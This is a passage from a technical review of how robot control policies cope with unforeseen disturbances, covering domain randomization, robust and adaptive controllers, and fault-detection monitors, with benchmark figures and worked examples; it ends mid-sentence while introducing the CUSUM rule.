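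By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The team also used random neural networks, rather than a trained adversary, to generate disturbances that represented physical effects missing from the simulator.

They measured the width of the training ranges by averaging the logarithm of each range's length, so an increase of 0.69 means that a typical range is twice as long. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand on a simpler task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long.

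| Training ranges | Width | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

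The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the "large" automatic ones. Both policies trained for nearly 14 days with the same computing power, and only the simulated conditions differed. The typical automatic range was at least 1.6 times as wide, and the policy trained on the automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the other. The simulated score did not predict this improvement, because the simulated test used the hand-set ranges, and the policy trained on them did slightly better there.

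The rest of the pattern is weaker evidence because the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run, and the two widest policies trained for even longer and at a larger scale.

Still, the real hand is a good test of unlisted differences, because it departs from the simulator in ways the team could not fully describe. An older policy shows how fragile a manually tuned match between the two can be. It averaged 18.8 successes in the earlier project but only 4.0 when the team ran it again, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had since changed.

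On the Rubik's cube, a full scramble took 43 successful moves: 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. The policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 moves. The best policy trained with automatically set ranges averaged 26.8, completing half of the scramble in six trials out of ten and all of it in two. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors for the face angles. With cameras alone, the same policy averaged 12.8 moves, reached the halfway point twice and never finished.

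The team then interfered with the hand in ways they had not trained for. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still completed several face turns and flips under all these conditions.

These disturbances were truly left out of training, but Akkaya and colleagues give no success counts for them, writing that "we do not quantify these experiments". The policy may therefore have lost almost none of its performance with the glove, or most of it. They also describe these tests only for their best policy, so it is unclear whether a policy with narrower training would have coped too.

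In 10,000 simulated trials with a robot hand, failures jumped when a random joint was disabled partway through a trial, then became less frequent. Even when the joint was broken from the start, the policy never fully matched its performance with a healthy hand. The policy had a memory, so it could identify such a change while running in a way that a policy without memory cannot.

### What recent tests held out

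*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks in which testers can disturb the robot's readings, its actions or its surroundings. Its "in-training" tests apply the disturbance during both training and testing, while its "post-training" tests apply it only during testing.

They used both kinds to assess PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated two-legged runner with random noise added to the readings or the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell faster when training had not included the noise. This is direct evidence that training on a disturbance helps against that same disturbance.

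For algorithms designed to be robust, however, Gu and colleagues ran only tests in which the disturbances were present during training. One of these algorithms, OMPO, performed significantly worse than in stable conditions even though it had trained under the changes, which were to gravity and wind in one task and body shape in another. These tests do not show how the robust algorithms would handle a kind of disturbance absent from their training.

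The same benchmark can also let a language model choose the false readings. On a simulated four-legged robot, these readings reduced PPO's performance more than uniform noise within the same limits did. As with pushes, the harm depends on much besides the size of the errors.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives a clearer held-out result for a method that learns robust policies from recorded data. The training data included no changes in the robot's body shape. When the testers changed the shape mildly, the method's performance fell by 42.1%, compared with 62.4% and 78.9% for two earlier methods. Robust training thus reduced the damage from an unfamiliar kind of change, but the loss was still large for a change that the testers classed as easy.

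Results from real robots vary more. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), people moved objects or otherwise disturbed the task while a robot arm worked. One method, which learns by imitating human corrections, closed a bin in 93% of undisturbed trials and 7% of disturbed ones. The paper's own method, SiLRI, hung up a decorative knot in 100% of undisturbed trials and 53% of disturbed ones, and most of its failures occurred because the gripper didn't close. It still picked up a spoon in 80% of disturbed trials.

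By contrast, *RL-100* (2025) reports an average success rate of 96.0% when people interfered with robots whose policies had trained only in normal conditions, with no further training before the test. Deliberately varied training is evidently not always necessary. Nudging a towel changes its position, but not how the towel or the robot's arm responds to forces. A policy that has learned to correct its own mistakes may therefore already be able to recover. The bin-closing policy probably had less practice at correcting mistakes, since the SiLRI paper attributes its collapse to overfitting to a small set of states. However, the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

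Changes in what a robot perceives can also hurt its performance. According to *RoboPRO* (2026), policies that score close to the maximum on standard manipulation tests do much worse after modest changes in camera position, lighting, the wording of instructions or the objects. *RobustRLlib* (2026), another benchmark, tests 44 shifts one at a time and also includes combinations.

### An opponent inside a learned model

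Worst-case training normally requires someone to specify what the adversary may change. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, try to derive this from data. Their robot arm serves a fried egg from a spatula, and whether the egg slides off or flips over depends on friction that the cameras cannot measure.

The arm uses a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will follow an action. It compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, z. No particular number in that list stands for friction, so the designers cannot simply give the opponent a range of friction values. They let it alter the model's predictions instead:

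min over a of max over f in F of E[J(z′)], with z′ drawn from f

Here a is the action, J is the cost of the next latent state z′, and F is a set of alternative predictions. A prediction belongs to F only if it is close to the model's own and its outcomes resemble the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by checking the model against recordings not used to train it. In one experiment, they chose limits meant to cover 99% of new runs, provided those runs resemble the recordings.

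A safety filter trained with the opponent steps in if a plausible bad outcome could lead to failure. On the real arm, with three spatula surfaces, the filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, the arm compared eight candidate plans by their worst plausible outcomes, and its success rate rose from 35% to 70%.

These improvements are large, but they don't show whether the training carries over to a kind of disturbance left out of it. In the simulated version, which used blocks instead of eggs, training and testing drew mass, friction and bounciness from the same ranges. For the real arm, Seo and Bajcsy do not report which spatula surfaces appeared in the 900 training recordings. They also acknowledge that the opponent cannot produce outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. If no egg in the recordings stuck to the spatula, training against this opponent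 is unlikely to prepare the arm for an egg that sticks.

### What caution costs

A policy trained on more conditions has to find behaviour that works in all of them, which is often slower or more timid than the best behaviour for any one. Seo and Bajcsy measured this with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it off course. With the calibrated limit on the opponent, their filter rejected 2.3% of safe states and accepted 6.6% of unsafe ones. With double that limit, it accepted only 0.7% of unsafe states but rejected 73.3% of safe ones. With half the calibrated limit, it rejected almost no safe states but accepted 27.1% of unsafe ones.

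A simulated arm that tilts one block to slide another onto a third shows what such false alarms do to a task. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 settings of mass, friction and bounciness. In the table, "unrestricted" means that they removed the requirement that outcomes resemble the training data:

| Safety filter | Completed | Failed | Ran out of time | Runs with no failure in any setting |
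|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 47% | 20% | 10 of 100 |
| Calibrated opponent | 34% | 11% | 55% | 77 of 100 |
| Unrestricted opponent | 5% | 6% | 89% | 90 of 100 |

The unrestricted filter is the safest of the three, but it makes the robot nearly useless. It prevented practically every failure and also every success when the physics was the same in every trial and a learned policy controlled the arm. Even the calibrated filter left the completion rate almost unchanged in the replay and turned most failures into delays.

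The replay overstates how much the filter hinders the task, because recorded actions cannot adjust after the filter has moved the arm. With a learned policy that chose its own actions under varied physics, the calibrated filter raised completion from 44% to 73%, and only 8% of trials ran out of time. With the unrestricted filter, none of those trials were completed and 43% still failed, despite its extreme caution.

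Domain randomization has drawbacks too. It raised the average error of OpenAI's vision system, which estimated the cube's orientation from camera images, from 4.0 to 6.5 degrees in simulation, though it cut the error on real images from 129 to 7.8 degrees. When the team fixed the randomization ranges from the start instead of widening them gradually, policies with wider ranges also took longer to train. The cube policies used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in all.

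Although disturbances during training can reduce performance, Gu and colleagues found that one safety-oriented algorithm, PCRPO, did better with them than without them. They suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance may help learning in general.

### The case against anticipating everything

Lehman and colleagues doubt that any of these methods addresses unknown unknowns. They use Knight's term "uncertainty" for these and argue that reinforcement learning leaves them out. Their case has six premises:

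1. The real world keeps producing situations that differ in kind from earlier ones, partly because billions of people keep inventing and changing things. No designer can anticipate all of them.
2. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the world in which a policy operates is the one in which it trained, and that this world stays the same.
3. Robust Markov decision processes, domain randomization and adversarial training relax that assumption only in ways that a researcher has specified. Lehman and colleagues call this approach "anticipate-and-train".
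4. Strong optimisation within such a description rewards a policy for relying on its assumptions, which can make the policy more fragile when they fail.
5. Nothing in theory guarantees that a neural network will respond sensibly to situations far from its training data.
6. Greater robustness is nevertheless possible, because evolution produces it without any such mathematics. Zebra mussels from Europe, for example, spread through the Great Lakes of North America, where their ancestors had never lived.

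They conclude that current methods may well not produce robustness to the unforeseen as a by-product, and that researchers should work on it directly.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, and they still apply when an algorithm widens the ranges. OpenAI's algorithm could extend the range for gravity to 14 metres per second squared, but it could not add a parameter for gloves.

Optimisation can plausibly make policies fragile, depending on what they optimise. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane that carries just enough fuel for its planned route, which is slightly more efficient on ordinary days and disastrous on unusual ones. An airline that also planned for headwinds would load more fuel, and the extra would help if a runway closed, even though nobody had planned for that. OpenAI's robot hand results fit this second case, since policies with wider training did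 better on hardware that the simulator modelled imperfectly.

The lack of a guarantee for neural networks is not evidence that they will fail, and the policies in *RL-100* coped well with interference they had not trained on. But Lehman and colleagues argue that even sensible generalisation can be the wrong response. They give the example of an unfamiliar mushroom whose features lie between those of edible ones. A network would probably classify it as food, but a cautious forager would leave it alone.

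The analogy with evolution is the weakest part of the argument. We remember zebra mussels because they spread and clogged water pipes, but we rarely notice species that died after reaching a new continent. Lehman and colleagues could reply that these failures support their view, because evolution makes many different bets and the bad ones die out. They call this "diversify-and-filter" and would like machine learning to use more of it. But this process preserves only life as a whole, while countless individuals and most species die, and a company with one design of car cannot rely on crashes to filter out bad designs because it has no others to fall back on.

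Using different policies within a fleet would still make its vehicles less likely to fail together. Lehman and colleagues point out that if hundreds of self-driving cars run the same policy, one rare kind of weather can make all of them fail on the same day. One of their proposals is to train many different solutions to the same task and discard those that do badly on unusual test cases written by people or language models. Those people or models would still have to imagine the test cases, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in training on situations that a language model invents.

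### Does variety force general strategies?

The main reply to Lehman and colleagues is the hypothesis behind OpenAI's robot hand. A neural network has limited capacity, so it cannot store a separate solution for each of an enormous number of simulated worlds. With enough variety, it has to learn a more general strategy, such as working out the properties of whatever the hand is holding. Such a strategy might also work in a world that no simulator generated.

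Lehman and colleagues reject a version of this reply. They argue that an agent trained on a fixed distribution of tasks practises all the skills those tasks require. When it meets a new task from the same distribution, it only has to recognise the familiar type and apply a solution it already has, so its training never rewards it for inventing a new one.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. When a cube slips in a gloved hand, OpenAI's policy can regrip it and turn it again, as it already did when the cube slipped for ordinary reasons. General strategies can therefore handle many new disturbances, because many of them call for responses the policy has already learned. Reversed wiring in the one-number robot, however, calls for an action that training always penalised. Training with more varied motor strengths would never teach the robot to steer the other way.

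The experiments so far support the reply for the first kind of disturbance. Wider training ranges improved transfer to a real hand when training time was matched, and robust training reduced the performance lost to an unfamiliar body shape. The experiments don't support the stronger hope that variety will eventually cover everything, since even the more robust method lost 42% of its performance after a mild change of shape. Lehman and colleagues call existing methods practical and useful, so evidence that variety helps does not refute them.

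None of these experiments varied the number of *kinds* of disturbance in training and then counted successes on a kind never used in training. OpenAI varied the width of the ranges and counted successes on the real hand, but not when it wore the glove. If variety forces general strategies, the drop in performance on an absent kind should keep shrinking as designers add other kinds, even when the absent kind requires an unfamiliar response. If Lehman and colleagues are right, the improvement should level off when the response is unfamiliar.

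## Can a policy adapt to a change it never met in training?

A policy without memory returns the same action for the same readings, whether the robot is walking on carpet or on ice. An adaptive policy can use recent experience to detect a change and act differently, as OpenAI's robot hand did when a joint failed partway through a trial. This helps with unknown unknowns only if it still works outside the disturbance family used in training. Tests differ in how far outside that family they go. Some make a familiar kind of change larger, such as a heavier load than any in training. Others introduce a new kind of change with a familiar effect, such as a soft mattress after training on uneven ground. The hardest tests introduce changes whose effects are also new.

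### Reading the conditions from recent motion

Many adaptive walking controllers build on Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RMA*. A joint rarely moves exactly as the controller commands. The difference depends on the load, the ground and the motors, and their method relies on this.

Training has two phases. In the first, a small network takes 17 values from the simulator that a real robot cannot measure directly, including friction, load and the strength of each motor, and compresses them into eight numbers. The policy learns to walk with these numbers as an extra input. In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of readings and commands. The simulated robot walks using the module's estimates, which are poor at first, so the module's training also covers stumbling. On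 the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

Kumar and colleagues first tested the method in simulated conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, such as loads of up to 7 kilograms instead of 6. The robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 52.1% without the adaptation module and 62.4% for a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization. A policy given the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%, so the adaptation module's estimates were nearly as useful.

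The real robot weighed 12 kilograms and could carry another 12, twice the heaviest load in training, but varying loads were already familiar from training. The robot also crossed a foam mattress in every trial and walked down the stairs of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although training had included neither stairs nor ground that gives way. These kinds of change were new, but their effect was similar to that of the uneven terrain used in training, which also makes feet land earlier or later than expected.

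Later work applies the same idea to the machine's own body. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) estimates a description of the robot as it walks, and its policy performed almost as well as one given the true description. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained specialist policies for 1,000 simulated quadrotors (four-propeller drones), then trained one small network with a memory to imitate them all. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Nine fell within the training ranges, which the team had made wide enough to cover virtually every realistic quadrotor. The tenth had a flexible frame, a kind of change absent from training. Most of this success therefore came from describing the possibilities in advance and training the policy to identify which one applied.

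*FADA* (2026) points out that in all these methods the policy stays fixed while its estimate of the conditions changes, so the policy can use new information only through the link between conditions and actions that it learned in training.

That link can do harm when the effect is new. Suppose the one-number robot, which normally corrects a tenth of its error at each step, has trained with motors of between half and full strength and has learned to double its commands when the motor seems weak. If the wiring is then reversed, each correction increases the error. The closest match in the robot's experience is the weakest motor, so it doubles its commands, and the error grows by 20% a step instead of 10%. A robot that starts 0.2 from its path passes its limit of 1 after nine steps, instead of 17 without adaptation. The adaptive controller in the example by Rohrs and colleagues failed for a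 similar reason.

### A memory that outlasts a fall

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used a six-layer network to extend the policy's memory from a fraction of a second to a maximum of about 18 seconds. They trained the network on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels.

LocoFormer also changes what training rewards. The policy gets several trials with the same robot, keeps its memory between them, and is scored on all of them. An early fall therefore lowers the total score less if the policy learns something from it that improves later trials. This partly answers Lehman and colleagues, who argued that training on a fixed set of tasks only teaches a policy to recognise the task and apply a known solution. LocoFormer's training rewards the policy for learning about the robot it is controlling, but only covers robots that its designers'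 generator can produce.

In simulation, the policy controlled ten existing robot models that it had not trained on. On average it covered 96% of the distance to the goal, compared with 99% for policies trained on each robot separately. Liu and colleagues then altered real robots:

| Change | Relation to training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts on the legs | Familiar kind, larger: legs far longer for the body than in training | A few unsteady steps, then stable walking |
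| Wheels locked while rolling | New kind, familiar response: some training robots walked | Switched to walking, and back to rolling when the wheels were free again |
| One knee locked | New effect: no three-legged robots in training | Tipped forward, then walked after 2–3 seconds |
| Lower legs cut off | New effect: four joints missing | Stepped in place, then walked after 7–8 seconds |
| Walking on two legs without ankle motors | Not stated | Fell at first, walked on the third trial |

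The locked knee and the missing lower legs are among the best evidence that a policy can adapt to changes outside the training family. The term "new effect" may overstate how unfamiliar they were, since training also varied leg proportions and joint limits widely, and a locked knee resembles a joint with an extremely narrow range. Liu and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations, without success rates, and the paper's figures for the missing lower legs are inconsistent, with 7–8 seconds in the text and "tens of seconds" in a caption. The policy took 500 times as much computing to train as a policy for one robot.

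### Searching a stored repertoire

An older way to handle damage is to prepare many behaviours in advance and search among them after the damage occurs. Cully, Clune and colleagues did this for a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in Nature in 2015). They classified gaits by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. For each of about 13,000 combinations of these shares, they stored the fastest gait that a two-week computer search found on a simulated, undamaged robot.

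When the real robot notices that it has slowed down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed. It then revises the predictions for similar gaits as well. After a first test of gait t, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for any gait g is

prediction(g) = map(g) + k(g, t)·(measured(t) − map(t))

where k is a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait and the damaged robot manages only 0.05. A close relative with a similarity of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.08. A very different gait with a similarity of 0.1 drops only from 0.25 to 0.225, so the robot is likely to try that one next. One failure thus rules out a whole family of gaits. The search also favours gaits whose speed is uncertain, and it ends when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the best prediction left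 on the map.

Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments in each of six conditions. The table gives median speeds after adaptation, with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait for comparison:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
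| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The search typically took 66 seconds and eight trials for the four kinds of damage. The same method found ways for a robot arm to drop a ball into a bin despite 14 different joint faults, usually in under 30 seconds.

The simulated robot was never damaged, so training included none of the faults. But the map already contained suitable responses, because some of its gaits barely used one leg or another. The results were much the same when the team sorted gaits by six randomly chosen measures instead of by leg use, so success did not seem to depend on a measure that anticipated leg damage. Searching the map helps only if some stored gait works on the damaged body.

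Each trial may also leave the robot leaning, turned around or in motion. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that has to start every trial from wherever the last one ended. These tests stayed closer to training. Kim's method learned from robots with amputated, fractured or locked legs, and the tests applied the same kinds of damage to other legs. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the gait it finally chose scored 0.086 higher than the robot's usual gait. Averaged over the whole recovery, the difference was only 0.009, which could be chance, so searching had no clear benefit while it was going on. Quality stayed low after amputations and fractures.

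*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026), a benchmark for soft robots, provides no repertoire. It combines a new body with a new motor failure and allows nine trials.

### Adjusting a few weights in flight

A drone in a strong wind cannot spend a minute on trials. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, therefore reduced what the drone has to learn in flight to a few numbers. Their controller estimates the force of the wind as

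f̂ = a₁·φ₁(s) + a₂·φ₂(s) + …

Here s describes the drone's motion, and each φ is a pattern that a neural network learned beforehand from 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds. The patterns capture how the force depends on the drone's motion, a relationship that is similar in all winds. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on capture the present wind. After every reading, 50 times a second, the controller adjusts the weights to reduce both the drone's distance from its planned path and the difference between the predicted and measured force.

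Training covered steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. The table gives the average distance from the path, in centimetres:

| Wind (m/s) | Relation to training | Slow correction only | Fast adaptation without learned patterns | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Within the range | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | Familiar kind, larger | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | Familiar kind, twice the range | 21.6 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
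| 8.5, rising and falling by 2.4 | Larger, and changing over time | 28.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement in strong wind came from adapting quickly, even without learned patterns. The middle method, a type of disturbance observer, needs no training data. Learned patterns reduced the remaining error by 35% in a wind within the training range but by only 22% at twice that range. They helped most in the changing wind, where they cut the error by 43%. O'Connell and colleagues attribute the other fast methods' weaker performance to a lag in estimating the force.

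The weights can only combine patterns that the network has learned. If a load swings on a cable under the drone, its pull depends on the cable's angle, which is not one of the network's inputs. The weights would have to keep changing to follow the pull.

Newer methods also learn the dynamics during flight. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adapted a neural model on a real quadrotor that carried 35% extra weight, and the drone followed its path better than with a fixed model. The quadrotor in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) began cautiously at 2.0 metres per second and reached 7.3 after about 100 seconds of correcting its model. It later kept to its course in a wind field that the controller had no information about. Extra weight and wind are common disturbances with familiar effects, so these results show that the methods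 learn quickly, but not that they can adapt to very unfamiliar changes.

Jin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Physics-Informed Adaptive Koopman Control for Stable Flight under Unknown Disturbances*, go further and learn how the disturbance itself evolves. A disturbance observer estimates the present push, whereas their method predicts the next several. A neural network converts recent measurements into a list of numbers z, chosen so that a fixed matrix A moves the list forward in time:

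z(k+1) = A·z(k)

A second matrix turns each predicted z back into a force, which the controller can counter in advance. At every step, the method compares the drone's motion with the prediction and adjusts both A and the network.

A swaying wind shows why this can work. If the wind on the one-number robot sways once a second, at thirty steps a second, then each push follows exactly from the two before it:

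d(k+1) = 1.956·d(k) − d(k−1)

The same two coefficients hold at any wind strength. Once the controller has learned them, it contains the oscillator that the internal model principle requires, and it can cancel the sway completely without being given the period. Jin and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing observers on a real quadrotor with a hanging load and strong aerodynamic forces. Both disturbances follow patterns that last long enough to learn, but a single sudden blow can't be predicted this way because no earlier pattern leads up to it.

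### Changing the route instead of the force

Even a policy that estimates a disturbance perfectly may be unable to counter it if the motors are too weak. *BRACE* (Choi, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a machine with limited motors, once a disturbance exceeds a certain strength, there is some position in the safe region and some direction of push for which no controller can meet the paper's safety condition. This threshold depends on the machine and the obstacles but not on the controller. In the paper's example, a vehicle with a top speed of 2 units meets a wind of 2.75. It cannot hold its position, but it can choose a route where drifting does no harm.

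Their small drone has to reach a goal among obstacles while the wind switches abruptly from one zone to the next. Two filters estimate the wind from the differences between predicted and actual motion. One assumes the wind changes slowly and the other assumes it can change suddenly, and the software continually updates the probability that each assumption is right. A learned planner receives the estimated wind, its uncertainty and these probabilities, and picks a new velocity twice a second. A conventional controller, running 40 times a second, carries out the planner's commands.

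The wind estimate helped much more when the drone could change its route. In a simulated corridor with two wind zones, the drone reached the goal in 65.6% of trials when it could use the estimate to change its route, compared with 51.2% for a planner that received no estimate and 47.4% for a controller that used the estimate but kept to a fixed route. On a map with four zones, the rates were 59.4%, 45.1% and 41.8%, respectively.

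In tests with a real 27-gram drone, blowers and virtual obstacles, the full method succeeded in 13 of 20 flights when both zones pushed the same way, compared with 5 of 20 without the estimate. When the zones pushed in opposite directions, it succeeded in 16 flights, compared with 11 without the estimate, a difference that could be due to chance.

The wind in *BRACE* was unknown to the drone, but the designers had anticipated it. The simulated tests drew it from the training distribution or a narrower one, which makes it a known unknown. On the real drone, the wind force reached about 0.6 times the drone's weight, slightly above the training maximum of 0.5. *BRACE* is therefore good evidence that a policy can adapt to sudden changes of a kind it met in training, but the paper reports no tests of other kinds.

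### A value for states nobody listed

The methods so far assume that the policy can at least represent the situation it is in. Zhu and colleagues consider an agent that reaches a state missing from its model. They estimate the reward it should expect from there as the average over all the states it knows. If the known states are worth 10, 8 and 6, a new one starts at 8. In the new state, the agent first takes the action with the highest average value across its known states. It then revises the new state's value by ordinary learning.

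They prove a limit on regret, which here is the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, it is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The first two terms also apply to the original algorithm, which knows every state from the start. The last term is the price of not knowing them, and it too grows only with √T.

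The proof needs strong assumptions. One of them, the "homeland condition", is that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state. The agent's first estimate of a new state is then, if anything, too optimistic, and experience corrects the estimate. If the new state is a cliff edge, the agent has to fall to learn that. In the model a fall does little harm, because every episode begins from the same starting state.

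Zhu and colleagues also assume that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading directly to every other state. With ten steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and an allowed failure probability of 5%, that minimum is about 0.41%. Over the first 100 episodes, or 1,000 steps, the chance of missing any given state is then at most 1.7%. But probabilities must add up to one, so the world can have no more than 244 states. In the paper's spacecraft example, every action on the launch pad would need some chance of leading directly to each place on the other planets. A walking robot also has continuous states, which they leave to future work. Still, their theorem shows that an agent can, in principle, learn well without a complete list of states.

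### The race between learning and falling

Suppose the wiring of the one-number robot reverses when the robot is 0.2 from its path. This time the controller knows that the wiring can reverse and only has to decide whether it has. The healthy and reversed models predict 0.9x and 1.1x for the next step, a difference of 0.2x. An ordinary push can mask one such difference, but the evidence accumulates. The controller can decide with about a 2% chance of error once the differences, squared and added, have a square root of four times the typical push. Ignoring how the pushes themselves move the robot, this gives:

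| Typical push (standard deviation) | Steps to identify the fault | Steps until the robot passes its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 17 |

In calm conditions, the controller has 13 steps to spare, or more than 0.4 seconds. With pushes of 0.1, it identifies the fault just as the robot passes the limit.

A deliberate test would be faster. At 0.2 from the path, the usual correction is only 0.02, which reveals little. A command to move the full 0.2 would bring the robot to 0 with healthy wiring and to 0.4 with reversed wiring. That difference is four times the typical push even in the roughest conditions, so one step is enough to identify the wiring while the robot is still inside its limit. If the controller stopped acting instead, the error would stop growing, but both models would predict the same motion and the controller would learn nothing about the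 wiring. Safe, small actions often produce the least informative data. This controller also already had the true explanation on its list, which it would not have with a real unknown unknown.

The time available to adapt depends on the machine. If a balancing robot's tilt grows by a factor of 2.7 every half second, it goes from 2 degrees to 30 in about 1.4 seconds. Rapid Motor Adaptation uses half a second of history, which fits within that time. LocoFormer needed 7–8 seconds after losing its lower legs, which would be too long for the balancing robot, and it had that time only because it could step in place without falling. Eschmann and colleagues tested directly whether a drone could adapt in time by switching their policy on in mid-air, and they report that it adapts "within milliseconds".

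Retraining the network itself usually takes longer. In simulation, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) limited the motors of one hind leg on a four-legged robot to a third of their speed. The robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell while it relearned. In the same study, a real model car needed about eight minutes to settle after the move from simulation. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) retrained a walking robot's policy for each new condition on about 30 minutes of data from the real robot, which made the condition part of the training data. The original policy had failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load or on oiled plastic, and the retrained ones succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. Computing can also limit how fast a policy adapts. In *Fast Online Adaptive Neural MPC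 via Meta-Learning* (2025), the adaptation step ran about twice a second, while the rest of the controller ran more than 250 times a second.

Boats usually have more time to adapt than walking robots, and they provide some of the published results from Learning Introspective Control (LINC), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *LINC* page, the programme is meant for situations where damage, unforeseen conditions or unexpected uses push a machine outside its design limits. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reports a successful demonstration on Army ground robots with hardware the size of a mobile phone. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on uncrewed boats, first 1.5 metres long and later 5 metres long.

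Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* reports results from tests of the boats, which included component failures and environmental hazards. Compared with manual control, recovery took 34% less time when the software assisted the operator and 61% less when it guided the boat. Time in the safe operating zone rose from 63% under manual control to 82% with assistance and 94% with software guidance. These are large improvements over manual control, but we would need a comparison with a non-adaptive autopilot to tell how much adaptation contributed. The figures also don't show how different the hazards were from the conditions in the software's training.

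Adaptation can fail under severe damage even when the system has time to adapt. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), a simulated robot learned corrections while operating, after its motors weakened, its joints stiffened or the friction increased. The corrections helped with mild and moderate faults, but at some of the most severe levels they made the robot perform worse than it did with the original policy alone. A controller may therefore need a limit on its corrections while it is still learning, or a backup controller that can take over.

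## Can a system tell that it has met something unforeseen?

Limiting a controller's corrections or switching to a backup controller helps only if it happens in time. To trigger these responses, engineers use a monitor, a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when conditions seem to have changed. A monitor doesn't need a description of the fault because it can compare current conditions with a record of normal operation.

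### Unusual readings and failed predictions

One option is to check whether the readings look familiar. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) does this for drones with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The network trained on 17,191 short windows of normal flight data, so it should rebuild familiar data well and unfamiliar data badly. The monitor raises an alarm when the average rebuilding error over four consecutive windows exceeds 0.3. No standard threshold exists, so the researchers chose this one by looking at their own data. 39 windows of normal data, from four flights, still exceeded it.

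A monitor can also predict the next state and measure the error, which engineers call the residual. For the robot whose distance from its path follows x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + d(k), the residual is

r(k) = x(k+1) − 0.9·x(k)

While the robot is healthy, the residual is the latest push, d(k). Suppose again that the pushes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives x a standard deviation of 0.23.

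If someone carries the robot to x = 0.8 and lets go, the reading is unusual, but the robot then returns as the model predicts. Only a monitor that checks for unusual readings would keep raising the alarm. Some faults make the predictions wrong while every reading stays in its usual range.

### False alarms and delay

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. At thirty steps a second and a limit of 0.3, random pushes alone set it off about once every 25 seconds. If a steady wind of 0.1 is added to the random pushes, the rule takes 1.5 seconds on average to detect it. Raising the limit to 0.4 reduces false alarms to one every 18 minutes but lengthens the delay to 25 seconds. The wind carries the robot to around x = 1, its safety limit, well before then.

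The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up weak evidence over many steps:

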